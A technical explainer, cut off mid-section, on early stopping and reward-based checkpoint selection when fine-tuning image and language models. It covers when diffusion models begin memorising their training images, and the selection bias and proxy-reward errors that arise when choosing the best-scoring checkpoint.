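# Early stopping and reward-based checkpoint selection in fine-tuning generative models, and the risk of overfitting to reference inputs

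## Checkpoints, rewards and reference inputs

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, either on a smaller, more specific set of data or against a reward, which is a number that scores the model's outputs. People fine-tune an image generator on photographs of one pet so that it can draw that pet, or a language model on written demonstrations so that it answers in a certain way. The examples the model should follow are its reference inputs. Training on a handful of them works well at first, but then the model overfits to the reference inputs, which means that it starts to reproduce their incidental features, such as the furniture in the photographs, and follows new prompts less closely. In the extreme case, called memorisation, the model outputs near copies of particular training examples.

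Early stopping is an old and simple remedy for overfitting. The developer ends training before the model fits the examples as closely as it can, or keeps a version saved before that point. It is hard to know which version to keep.

### Five photographs of a dog

Training lowers the training loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its examples. Each step slightly changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step.

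A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Its usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For a prompt $x$ and a written answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

which is low when the model gives the written answer a high probability.

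A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt. To train one, the developer mixes noise $\epsilon$ into a real image $x_0$ and has the network predict the noise. Miao, Kothawade and colleagues (2024), in *Subject-driven Text-to-Image Generation via Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the noisy image and the loss as

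$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $t$ is the noise level, $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image survives at that level, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess. Nothing in this formula separates the subject of a photograph from its background.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a diffusion model on about five photographs of one dog, all on the same sofa. Each has the caption "a photo of [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters that stands for this dog. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, using three to five photographs per subject. The developer then prompts the model for the [V] dog on the Moon. Early checkpoints produce a generic dog on the Moon, and later ones produce this particular dog there. Still later checkpoints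 produce the sofa regardless of the prompt.

The case is a composite, but researchers have seen each part of it. Ruiz and colleagues noticed outputs reverting to the few views in the photographs, especially after too much training. In one of Miao and colleagues' settings, every generated picture contained a sofa because every training photograph did. *DreamBlend* (Ram, Neiman and colleagues, 2024) tracked a model being fine-tuned on a backpack for 1,000 steps, using a prompt for the backpack on a cobblestone street. At step 5 the model got the street right but not the backpack. By step 250 the backpack was right, but a bush in the scene had turned into tree bark from the photographs. At step 1,000 the model turned any starting noise into one of the input photographs. The problem persists in newer image models. *T-LoRA* (Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues, 2025), which uses a single photograph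 per subject, still aims to reduce the leakage of backgrounds and poses in SD-XL and FLUX-1.dev.

A fixed number of steps would be the easiest stopping rule, but a number that works in one case may not work in another, so the developer has to measure. Ruiz and colleagues got good results at around 1,000 steps, using an extra loss term that preserves the model's ability to draw ordinary members of the subject's class. At the same count, the backpack model was already copying its reference images. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) reran the DreamBooth recipe in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* and found that its best checkpoint fell anywhere between 400 and 800 steps, depending on the object.

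### Why the measure is often a reward

The standard way to detect overfitting is to hold some data back from training. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's fit on its training data and its fit on other data, and calls a large gap overfitting. Developers usually split the held-out data into a validation set, which they use for choices such as which checkpoint to keep, and a test set, which they use only for the final measurement.

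Five photographs leave few to hold out for validation. Holding out a sixth taken on the same sofa would hardly help, because a model that had memorised the sofa would fit that photograph too. The developer can hold out prompts instead. A prompt such as "this dog on the Moon" has no reference photograph from which to compute a loss, so the developer needs a reward to score the generated image. There are several kinds of reward.

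A similarity measure compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network uses to represent an image or a text. The networks CLIP and ALIGN embed both, so either can measure how close a generated picture is to the reference photographs and to the prompt. DINO embeds only images. Ram and colleagues consider it better for checking whether the picture shows the same object as the photographs, such as a particular backpack, because its training did not teach it to ignore differences between images that fit the same description.

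A learned preference model is a network trained on many choices between pairs of outputs to predict which one people would choose. A rule checks the output mechanically. For example, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, count how many of a language model's answers to mathematics problems exactly match the correct ones. A judge is a person or another model that grades outputs on request.

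Choosing a checkpoint for the dog requires measuring similarity to both the photographs and the prompt. Similarity to the photographs alone favours the checkpoint that draws the sofa, while similarity to the prompt alone favours the one that draws a generic dog. Ram and colleagues therefore rank checkpoints by an F1 score, a kind of average that stays low when either part is low. Miao and colleagues combine two ALIGN similarities in much the same way in their λ-Harmonic reward.

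### The procedure

Whatever quantity ranks the checkpoints is the selection signal. It can be a validation loss or a task accuracy; here it is a reward. Selection by reward then looks like this:

```
best = -infinity; misses = 0
for step = 1 to N:
    update the weights on the reference inputs
    if step is a multiple of k:
        save a checkpoint
        generate outputs for the held-out prompts
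        score = average reward of those outputs
        if score > best:
            best = score; keep this checkpoint; misses = 0
        else:
            discard this checkpoint; misses = misses + 1
        if misses = p: stop
return the kept checkpoint
```

Miao and colleagues set $k$ to 40 and $N$ to 400, which gives ten candidate checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues had four. Ram and colleagues had 48 per subject and generated ten images for each of 25 prompts at every checkpoint, so choosing a single checkpoint could take 12,000 images.

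Scoring checkpoints takes less compute when training already produces scored outputs. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that averages rewards from the latest stretch of training over only the samples on which the model was least certain. This adds negligible compute, but the score comes from training prompts, so it cannot substitute for held-out data.

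### Stopping a run, or picking from a finished one

The procedure above picks the best checkpoint so far and stops the run after $p$ evaluations in a row without improvement, where $p$ is called the patience. Without the stopping rule, it would still return the best checkpoint, chosen from all those up to step $N$.

Papers often use "early stopping" both for ending training early and for keeping the best checkpoint from a completed run. Miao and colleagues use it for keeping the best-scoring checkpoint of a 400-step run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, distinguish "post-hoc checkpoint selection" from "patience-based early stopping". Training can also stop early without the best checkpoint being kept. This is the default in Keras, a widely used programming library. According to its *early stopping* documentation, the tool returns the weights from the last step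 of training unless the user turns on a separate setting that restores the best ones. With a patience of ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), a user who keeps the default can end up with a model ten epochs past its best.

The best signal for choosing a checkpoint can depend on whether training runs to its end or stops under a patience rule, because a patience rule also uses the signal to decide when to stop and therefore which checkpoints exist. Apicella and colleagues compared the two approaches using classifiers trained on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. When every run went to its end, selecting by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often did as well as selecting by a validation loss, or better. Under a patience rule, the same metrics could do worse than the losses. A likely reason is that accuracy rises only when some example flips from wrong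 to right, so it can stay flat long enough to trigger a stop while the model is still improving. These results are for classifiers, and it would be a guess to say that an average reward over generated images behaves the same way.

The trade-off between patience and training time has a long history. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, compared 14 stopping rules from three families. Write $E_{va}(t)$ for the validation error after epoch $t$ and $E_{opt}(t)$ for the lowest validation error up to then. The generalisation loss, in per cent, is

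$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right).$$

- The GL rules stop as soon as this loss passes a threshold.
- The PQ rules divide it by a measure of recent progress on the training set, so that a run which is still learning fast gets more time.
- The UP rules ignore the size of the rise and stop once the validation error has gone up in $s$ successive strips of five epochs. They are the closest relatives of today's patience rule.

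In every family of rules, the run's result is the set of weights with the lowest validation error rather than simply the last set, so these rules determine both when training stops and which checkpoint is kept.

Real validation curves can have many local minima, unlike the smooth ones drawn in textbooks. One of Prechelt's had 16 before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and its lowest point was at epoch 205. Stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have missed that point, but the validation error would have been only 1.1% worse. Across 1,296 training runs, the slowest stopping rules lowered test error by about 4% compared with the fastest and took roughly four times as long. In about a fifth of the runs, even the slowest rules missed the lowest validation error that any rule found. The networks had at most 32 hidden units, so these percentages do not carry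 over to image generators, but one bad evaluation is probably weak evidence of overfitting there too.

For the dog, it is fairly easy to choose to finish the run and then pick a checkpoint. Miao and colleagues report that the entire process takes 5 to 20 minutes on one small cluster of Google's AI chips, so finishing takes little time and avoids stopping at a temporary dip. When training occupies many processors for days, stopping early saves significant money, as Dive into Deep Learning points out.

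### Three jobs for one score

A developer can use a reward in three ways. The first is to train the model, by adjusting the weights so that outputs earn a higher reward. The second is to select the checkpoint, and the third is to report the result in a paper or product announcement. Apicella and colleagues make the same distinction for classifiers, between the training loss, the validation criterion and the target metric.

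When a reward trains the model, a second term usually holds the model back:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(x, c)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{ref}).$$

Here $r(x,c)$ is the reward for output $x$ given prompt $c$, and $p_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the outputs of the new model $p_\theta$ have drifted from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. The frozen copy is usually called the reference model, but it has nothing to do with reference inputs. Staying close to the reference model means keeping the ability to draw the Moon, while staying close to the reference inputs means copying the photographs.

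Using the same score to train a model and to select its checkpoint causes problems. Nearly every automatic score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for a better but more expensive gold reward, such as the considered judgement of people who look at the images. Training on a proxy pushes the outputs towards whatever raises it, even where the proxy is wrong. Past some point, the gold reward can fall while the proxy keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Selecting the checkpoint with the same proxy will then keep the one that has gained most from the proxy's errors.

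Using the same score to select a checkpoint and to report its performance also introduces selection bias, because part of the selected checkpoint's lead comes from luck on the items used to select it. Chang and colleagues found that the selected checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on the questions used for selection, but by 0.05 points on unseen questions.

When the same measure is used to select a checkpoint and to evaluate it, copying from the reference images can inflate the reported score, as luck can. Zeng and colleagues chose the checkpoints whose pictures most closely matched the training photographs, then reported similarity to those photographs as their result. They treated DreamBooth the same way, so the comparison between the methods was fair in that respect. But if a checkpoint had started to copy a background, this could have improved both its chance of being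 selected and its published score. Miao and colleagues used their ALIGN-based reward for training, checkpoint selection and evaluation, although they also report CLIP and DINO scores, which come from other networks.

The two defects need different repairs. Fresh prompts remove the luck, even if the reward stays the same, but they don't fix a mistake in the reward itself. If the reward is too high for pictures with sofas, it will be too high for them on new prompts as well. To catch that, the developer needs a second score that does not share the mistake, or people to look at the pictures.

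## Theory: why stopping early limits memorisation

Choosing a checkpoint by its score only helps if the run contains one that has learned the dog but has not yet begun to copy the photographs. There is a theoretical reason to expect such a checkpoint. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, learns some things much faster than others, and it tends to learn the details peculiar to a single example last. The argument is easiest to follow in linear least squares, where the algebra is exact.

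### Fast and slow directions

Least squares looks for weights $\beta$ that bring the predictions $X\beta$ close to the targets $y$, where the table $X$ has one row of input features for each of $n$ examples. Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero and repeats

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \frac{\eta}{n}X^{\top}(y - X\beta),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The problem splits into independent directions, each a fixed combination of the features. A direction has a strength $s^2$, which is the average squared size of the inputs along it. Every step closes a fraction $\eta s^2$ of the gap that remains in that direction, so after $t$ steps gradient descent has learned a fraction

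$$1 - (1 - \eta s^2)^t$$

of what it would learn there if it ran for ever.

Ridge regression limits overfitting in a more explicit way. It trains to the end but adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ on large weights, and it learns a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ of each direction. The two methods roughly correspond when $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 50 steps, that makes $\lambda = 0.2$:

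| Direction | Gradient descent, 50 steps | Ridge, λ = 0.2 | Steps to learn 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, $s^2 = 1$ | 99.5% | 83% | 44 |
| Weak, $s^2 = 0.01$ | 4.9% | 4.8% | about 4,600 |

Leaving the weak direction mostly unlearned helps when the targets contain noise. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) derives an error formula in which noise adds to each direction an error proportional to the square of the learned fraction, divided by $s^2$. At the end of training, the weak direction therefore has 100 times as much error from noise as the strong one. After 50 steps it has only about a quarter as much, but gradient descent has also missed 95% of any real pattern in the weak direction, so stopping then helps only if that direction contains mostly noise.

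The table also shows where early stopping and ridge differ. They treat the weak direction almost identically, but ridge holds back the strong one as well, and no choice of $\lambda$ makes them agree in every direction. Ali and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, the error of gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at the matching $\lambda$. The reverse doesn't hold. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show that the error of ridge can exceed that of gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples, even at the best $\lambda$. They also construct problems where gradient descent, even when stopped at the best moment, has a larger error than a single pass through the data one example at a time, by a similar factor, so early stopping isn't always the best way to limit overfitting.

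Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights rather than from zero. In the linear case, the same algebra still applies to the difference between the current weights and the starting ones, so stopping early acts like a penalty on distance from the pretrained model. This is similar to the KL penalty, except that the KL penalty restrains the model's outputs rather than its weights.

### The perfect denoiser is a copier

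Training to the end in least squares gives a noisy answer, but in a diffusion model it gives a network that is useless for generating new images, because the network with the lowest possible training loss can only return its training images.

To see why, take a noisy image $x_t$ and ask for the best guess at the clean image behind it. (Guessing the clean image and guessing the noise are the same task, since $x_t$ and either one determine the other.) A squared-error loss is lowest when the guess is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by how likely each is. With a finite training set the only candidates are the training images $x^1, \dots, x^n$, so the best guess is

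$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x^i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x^i\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right).$$

At high noise the weights $w_i$ are nearly equal, so the guess is close to an average of the whole training set. As the noise falls, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight. Suppose the squared distance from $x_t$ to another image is 1 unit greater than to the nearest one. When the noise variance $1-\alpha_t$ is 0.5, that image gets 37% of the nearest image's weight. When the variance is 0.05, it gets about 0.005%. The last steps of generation therefore move the picture onto a single training image.

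According to Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, a network at this optimum can avoid memorisation only if the training set grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which for images is the number of pixel values. A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new cases. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that has fully memorised its training set, by contrast, cannot generate anything new. Diffusion models therefore work well because training has not reached the optimum.

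### Two time scales

Bonnaire and colleagues studied how long a model takes to get close enough to that goal to start copying. They trained U-Nets (a kind of network common in image generators) with 1 to 16 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are closer. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

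In the 4-million-parameter network, quality levelled off at about 100,000 steps regardless of the number of training photographs. Copying began later, at roughly 300 steps per training image. A model trained on 1,024 photographs produced no copies at step 190,000, but 47% of its images were copies by step 1.62 million.

Bonnaire and colleagues repeated the runs with every photograph included in every step, for sets of 128 to 512 photographs. The training time before copying began still grew in proportion to the size of the set, which rules out the explanation that copying starts later because the model sees each photograph less often in a larger set.

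Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same law in much larger models, with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 small colour images from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, at about the time memorisation began, and made no copies at that point. A curve fitted to sets of at most 2,048 images predicted the onset for 16,384 images with an error of 12%. The onset was also proportional to the size of the training set in a diffusion model that generates text.

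I find their evidence from pairs of models the most convincing.

They trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same starting noise. Until memorisation began, the two models produced almost the same faces, though not always coherent ones. After that, each model's images became more like its own training photographs. So before memorisation began, the models had learned what faces have in common and very little about which faces were in their training sets.

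The mechanism is the same as in least squares. Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which only the last layer learns, so the network again learns each direction at its own speed. The directions fall into two well-separated groups, a fast one that captures the general distribution and a slow one that captures the particular training sample. Favero and colleagues explain why the second group is slow. Each of the $P$ training examples makes up $1/P$ of the data, and its pull acts only in a small neighbourhood around it, so the strength of that direction is proportional to $1/P$ and the time to learn it is proportional to $P$. Strictly, this is a lower bound for a class of models simpler than image generators, but the experiments agree with it.

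A larger training set delays copying, but the model may still start copying before it learns what the developer wants. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, tested this with artificial images of 36 black or white cells, divided into groups that each had to contain an even number of cells of one colour. A diffusion model learned the rule in about 1,000 steps with groups of two, 10,000 with groups of three and 100,000 with groups of four, while copying began at nearly the same point in each case. With groups of six and 1,024 or 2,048 examples, the model started copying first and never learned the rule, but it did learn the rule with about 4,000 examples or more. GPT-style models, which generate one token at a time, also showed separate time scales for learning the rule and copying.

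### From thousands of images to five

Memorisation starts later in proportion to the number of training images, which protects large datasets but not very small ones. At 300 steps per image, the small U-Net would begin to copy five photographs after about 1,500 steps, long before the 100,000 it needs to draw a decent face. With fewer than about 330 images, a model trained from scratch would start copying before it could draw a decent face, so no checkpoint would be good.

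Fine-tuning on a dog, however, starts from a pretrained model that can already draw dogs, sofas and the Moon, so most of the slow general learning is over before the run begins. The model only has to learn this one dog, and Ram and colleagues' results for a backpack suggest that a few hundred steps may be enough. Because there is less to learn, there can again be a window between learning the dog and copying the training images, even though copying still comes early.

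Favero and colleagues tested the law on a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, on sets of up to 8,192 captioned images, and the step at which the validation loss diverged from the training loss was again proportional to the size of the set. With 8,192 images, the pictures generated at step 8,192 were about as varied as the dataset. By step 262,144, the similarity of generated pictures to their nearest training image had doubled, and some were plain replicas. Long fine-tuning causes memorisation so dependably that *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) uses it, with 500 passes over 2,500 images, to produce a memorising model on which to try a remedy.

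So the onset of memorisation probably remains proportional to the number of training images in fine-tuning, but the constant does not stay the same. For five images, the faces experiment gives an onset of 1,500 steps, the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to their artificial images gives about 220, and the Stable Diffusion run gives about 5. The last figure is far too low, since the backpack model had barely begun to learn its subject at step 5. It is also unreliable because the learning rate in the Stable Diffusion run was still warming up for the first 5,000 steps. None of the image experiments used fewer than 128 examples, so five is far outside their range.

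Researchers disagree about whether the onset of memorisation depends on the number of training steps or on the number of times the model sees each image. Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues conclude that it depends on the number of steps. But Marion and Wu varied the batch size (the number of images per step) from 16 to 128 on CIFAR-10 and found that doubling it halved the number of steps before memorisation. If they are right, a step count that is safe at one batch size can be unsafe at a larger one.

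These theories also don't explain why a model would learn the sofa later than the dog. They treat memorisation as learning what sets one example apart from the rest, but the sofa is in all five photographs, so a linear learner would pick it up as fast as the dog. If the model does learn the sofa later in practice, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the pretrained model or in the caption, which mentions a dog but no sofa. And since no photograph shows the dog on the Moon, the output for that prompt depends on how the network generalises from what it has learned.

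### Rival explanations

Early stopping is one of several proposed reasons why diffusion models do not simply copy. Marion and Wu review the others.

- **Capacity.** A network that is too small for its dataset cannot store it, however long it trains. This offers no protection when a model with hundreds of millions of parameters meets five photographs.
- **Large learning rates.** Gradient descent with big steps cannot settle in a sharp minimum, a solution where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. In least squares, for instance, it overshoots further at every step once $\eta s^2$ exceeds 2. The memorising solution is typically sharp, so a high enough learning rate should keep the model out of it.
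- **The loss itself.** Learning to remove noise, which is also known as score matching, may favour solutions that follow the overall shape of the data. Some theoretical results show that it is easier to learn which images are plausible at all than to learn exactly how probable each one is, so a model could get the general shape right before it memorises.
- **Architecture.** Convolutional networks process every patch of an image in the same way, which may push them towards recombining local features instead of storing whole pictures.

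These explanations are compatible with early stopping, and nobody has worked out how they interact. One weakness of the learning-rate argument is that it describes where training ends. In Marion and Wu's runs, higher learning rates improved the best image quality, but the improvement appeared before memorisation began and made little difference afterwards. This mechanism also probably helps little in fine-tuning, where learning rates are often low. The Stable Diffusion run that ended in replicas used a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, half the lowest rate in Marion and Wu's sweep.

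Marion and Wu think the question of why large diffusion models don't memorise is largely settled. In their account, memorisation begins after a training time proportional to the size of the dataset, and for a big dataset that time exceeds any reasonable amount of training. This seems right for big datasets, but someone fine-tuning on five photographs can easily train past that point.

### When the window closes

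The theory gives a reason to look for a good checkpoint in a particular run, but it does not predict the step number. When memorisation begins depends on the learning rate, the model, the data and possibly the batch size. Larger models start copying sooner, but they also learn sooner, so size alone does not determine the length of the window between learning and copying.

Memorisation also begins at different times for different training images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that a model trained on 10,000 faces reproduced common-looking faces earlier in training and unusual ones later. A checkpoint can therefore already be copying some of its training images but not others.

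The developer therefore has to measure something during the run, and the usual measurements can fail. Validation loss rose at about the right time in the experiments on faces and CIFAR-10. But in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures, and validation loss fell throughout, even as the share of copies climbed to 100% for every set but the largest. A patience rule based on that loss would never have stopped the run. FID can fail too. Marion and Wu found that it was nearly the same whether they compared the outputs with training images or with unseen ones, even as the model went from generating new pictures to copying its training images. It also improved, worsened and improved again during one run, which could make a patience rule stop the run too soon.

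Sule and colleagues propose a different signal, the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the input image changes. On faces, the curvature for training images and for held-out images diverged at about the step where copying began to rise sharply, so a developer could stop training when the gap passes a threshold. Measuring the gap takes little compute because it requires no generated images. On ImageNet, however, the gap peaked when most of the models were already memorising, so the method depends heavily on the choice of threshold. It also needs held-out images, so for the dog the developer would still have to score pictures generated for new prompts.

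## Theory: what happens when the best-scoring checkpoint is chosen

Even if a run contains a good checkpoint and the developer scores every checkpoint on new prompts, the highest score can belong to the wrong one. To keep luck apart from the reward's own mistakes, write the score of checkpoint $i$ as

$$S_i = q_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the checkpoint's true quality, meaning the average gold reward of its outputs. The bias $b_i$ is the amount by which the proxy overrates those outputs on average. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ arises because the developer scores only a limited number of them. (Selection bias, despite its name, comes from the noise.)

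### How lucky the winner is

Suppose that $k$ checkpoints are equally good, that the proxy has no bias, and that the noise in each score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest scorer is then just the luckiest, and its score overstates its quality by the largest of the $k$ draws. One draw falls below $z\sigma$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, so all $k$ do with probability $\Phi(z)^k$. The slope of that function is the probability density of the largest draw, so the average overstatement is

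$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, k\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\varphi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The integral is 1.54 for ten checkpoints and 1.87 for twenty.

$\sigma$ depends on how much the developer measures. If a language model answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run, its accuracy on $n$ questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$. That is 8.1 percentage points for 32 questions and 1.4 for 1,024.

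| Equally good checkpoints | Overstatement in units of σ | On 32 questions | On 1,024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 15.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 48 | 2.23 | 18.1 points | 3.2 points |

The overstatement in the best checkpoint's score depends far more on the number of validation questions than on the number of checkpoints. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, show that when candidates share one validation set of $n$ questions, the overstatement shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of questions halves it. With independent normal noise, it grows no faster than $\sqrt{2\log k}$ in the number of candidates $k$, so saving checkpoints twice as often adds little.

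The overstatement doesn't depend on the noise being normal. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $w$ be the checkpoint with the highest score and $t$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$S_w - q_w \;\ge\; S_w - q_t \;\ge\; S_t - q_t,$$

because $q_t$ is the highest quality and $S_w$ the highest score. If the proxy has no bias, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. Each score can be fair on its own and the winner's will still be too high on average.

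The winner's score is most overstated when the candidates are equally good. With two checkpoints, the average overstatement is $0.56\sigma$ if their true qualities are equal but only $0.21\sigma$ if they differ by $2\sigma$, because the better checkpoint usually wins even without a lucky score.

A checkpoint can have an inflated score and still be a good choice. If all the checkpoints are equally good, keeping the luckiest does no harm, provided that the developer doesn't believe its score. The choice matters when noise gives a worse checkpoint the highest score. With two candidates and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each score, the expected loss of quality is largest when their true quality differs by about $1.06\sigma$, but is still only $0.24\sigma$. On 32 questions at around 70% accuracy, that is about 2 percentage points.

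### Neighbouring checkpoints make the same mistakes

These figures are too pessimistic for checkpoints of one run, because they assume independent noise. Checkpoints saved 40 steps apart have nearly the same weights, and the developer normally scores them on the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, all the scores drop together and the ranking hardly changes.

Ben-Haim reproduces a simple example of this from the 2006 paper in which Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option with the higher estimate usually looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, the winning estimate is too high only half the time, and there is no overstatement on average.

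Between these extremes, suppose the noise in any two checkpoints' scores has correlation $\rho$. The shared part of the noise doesn't affect which checkpoint is chosen, so the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For example, if each checkpoint gets 70% of questions right, and for any two checkpoints one is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, compared with 42% if their errors were independent, the correlation is 0.76. The overstatement for ten checkpoints then falls from $1.54\sigma$ to $0.75\sigma$, which is 6 percentage points on 32 questions and about 1 on 1,024.

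Separately designed models also tend to make errors on the same inputs. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. They showed that, because of this similarity, the same test set could safely evaluate about four times as many models as the usual calculation allows. Checkpoints from a single training run are probably even more similar to each other.

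Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts is better than drawing new prompts for each. For an image generator, the developer can also reuse the same starting noise. This makes the comparison more precise without extra computation.

### Overfitting the selection signal

Noise does more damage when the developer has many settings to adjust. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this with small classifiers whose settings they tuned automatically. They created 1,000 training sets of 64 examples each from an artificial problem with unlimited test data, so they could measure the true error. The tuning minimised cross-validation error, which comes from repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

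The cross-validation error fell throughout tuning, but on average the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose. Tuning the settings had caused overfitting, just as training a model can, and stopping early would have helped here too.

In another experiment, they kept the training set fixed and changed only the validation set. With 64 validation examples, the selected classifiers ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted, depending on which examples were in the set. With 256, the selected settings clustered much more closely around the best ones.

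In their tests on 13 standard datasets, a classifier with a separate adjustable scale for every input feature had a significantly higher test error on most of the datasets than one with a single shared scale, often despite a better selection score. This happened even though the more flexible classifier can do everything the simpler one can. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, switching from a shared scale to separate scales lowered the selection error from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

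Choosing a checkpoint offers much less freedom, because the developer chooses only the training step, often from just ten or twenty values. But developers rarely tune the step alone. If they also use the same few prompts to choose the learning rate, the weight of an extra loss term and the wording of the captions, the situation starts to resemble the heart disease example.

Cawley and Talbot also tested the common shortcut of choosing the settings once using all the data and only then splitting the data to measure performance. This made the error look lower on all 13 datasets, by as much as 1.19 points on a breast cancer dataset. Differences of that size can exceed those between competing methods. They recommend treating selection as part of training and repeating it in every trial, using only data held out of the final test.

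### More data removes noise but not bias

Cawley and Talbot argue that a selection signal doesn't have to be unbiased. If every checkpoint's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, and selecting with a slightly biased signal that has little noise can give better results than selecting with an unbiased but very noisy one. Bias does harm when it varies from one checkpoint to the next.

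A reward that overrates copies has this kind of bias. As the run continues, the model copies more, so the reward overrates later checkpoints by more. Suppose one checkpoint draws the dog well in new scenes and has a true quality of 0.70. A later one keeps bringing back the sofa and has a true quality of 0.60, but the reward overrates it by 0.15. Their expected scores are 0.70 and 0.75, so the sofa checkpoint should win. If the scores of individual images vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that it does win depends on how many images the developer scores:

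| Images scored per checkpoint | Chance of keeping the copying checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 250 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% |

When the reward favors the wrong checkpoint, noise in a score based on only ten images sometimes leads the developer to choose the better one anyway. This almost never happens with 250 images, the number that Ram and colleagues generated per checkpoint. That isn't a reason to score fewer images, because when the reward favors the right checkpoint, noise would lead the developer to choose a worse one just as often. But a precise score can still be wrong, because scoring more images reduces noise without correcting the reward's mistakes.

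Even when bias varies from checkpoint to checkpoint, the top scorer still tends to be better than average if the bias is unrelated to quality. If quality and bias are also normally distributed with equal variance, and the scores have no noise, half of the winner's expected lead over the average score comes from higher quality. Selection works less well in the sofa example because the bias rises as quality falls.

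### How far picking can move the outcome

Selection can only return a candidate that already exists, which limits the damage a bad reward can do. This limit is easiest to calculate for best-of-$n$ sampling, where a model generates $n$ independent outputs for one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

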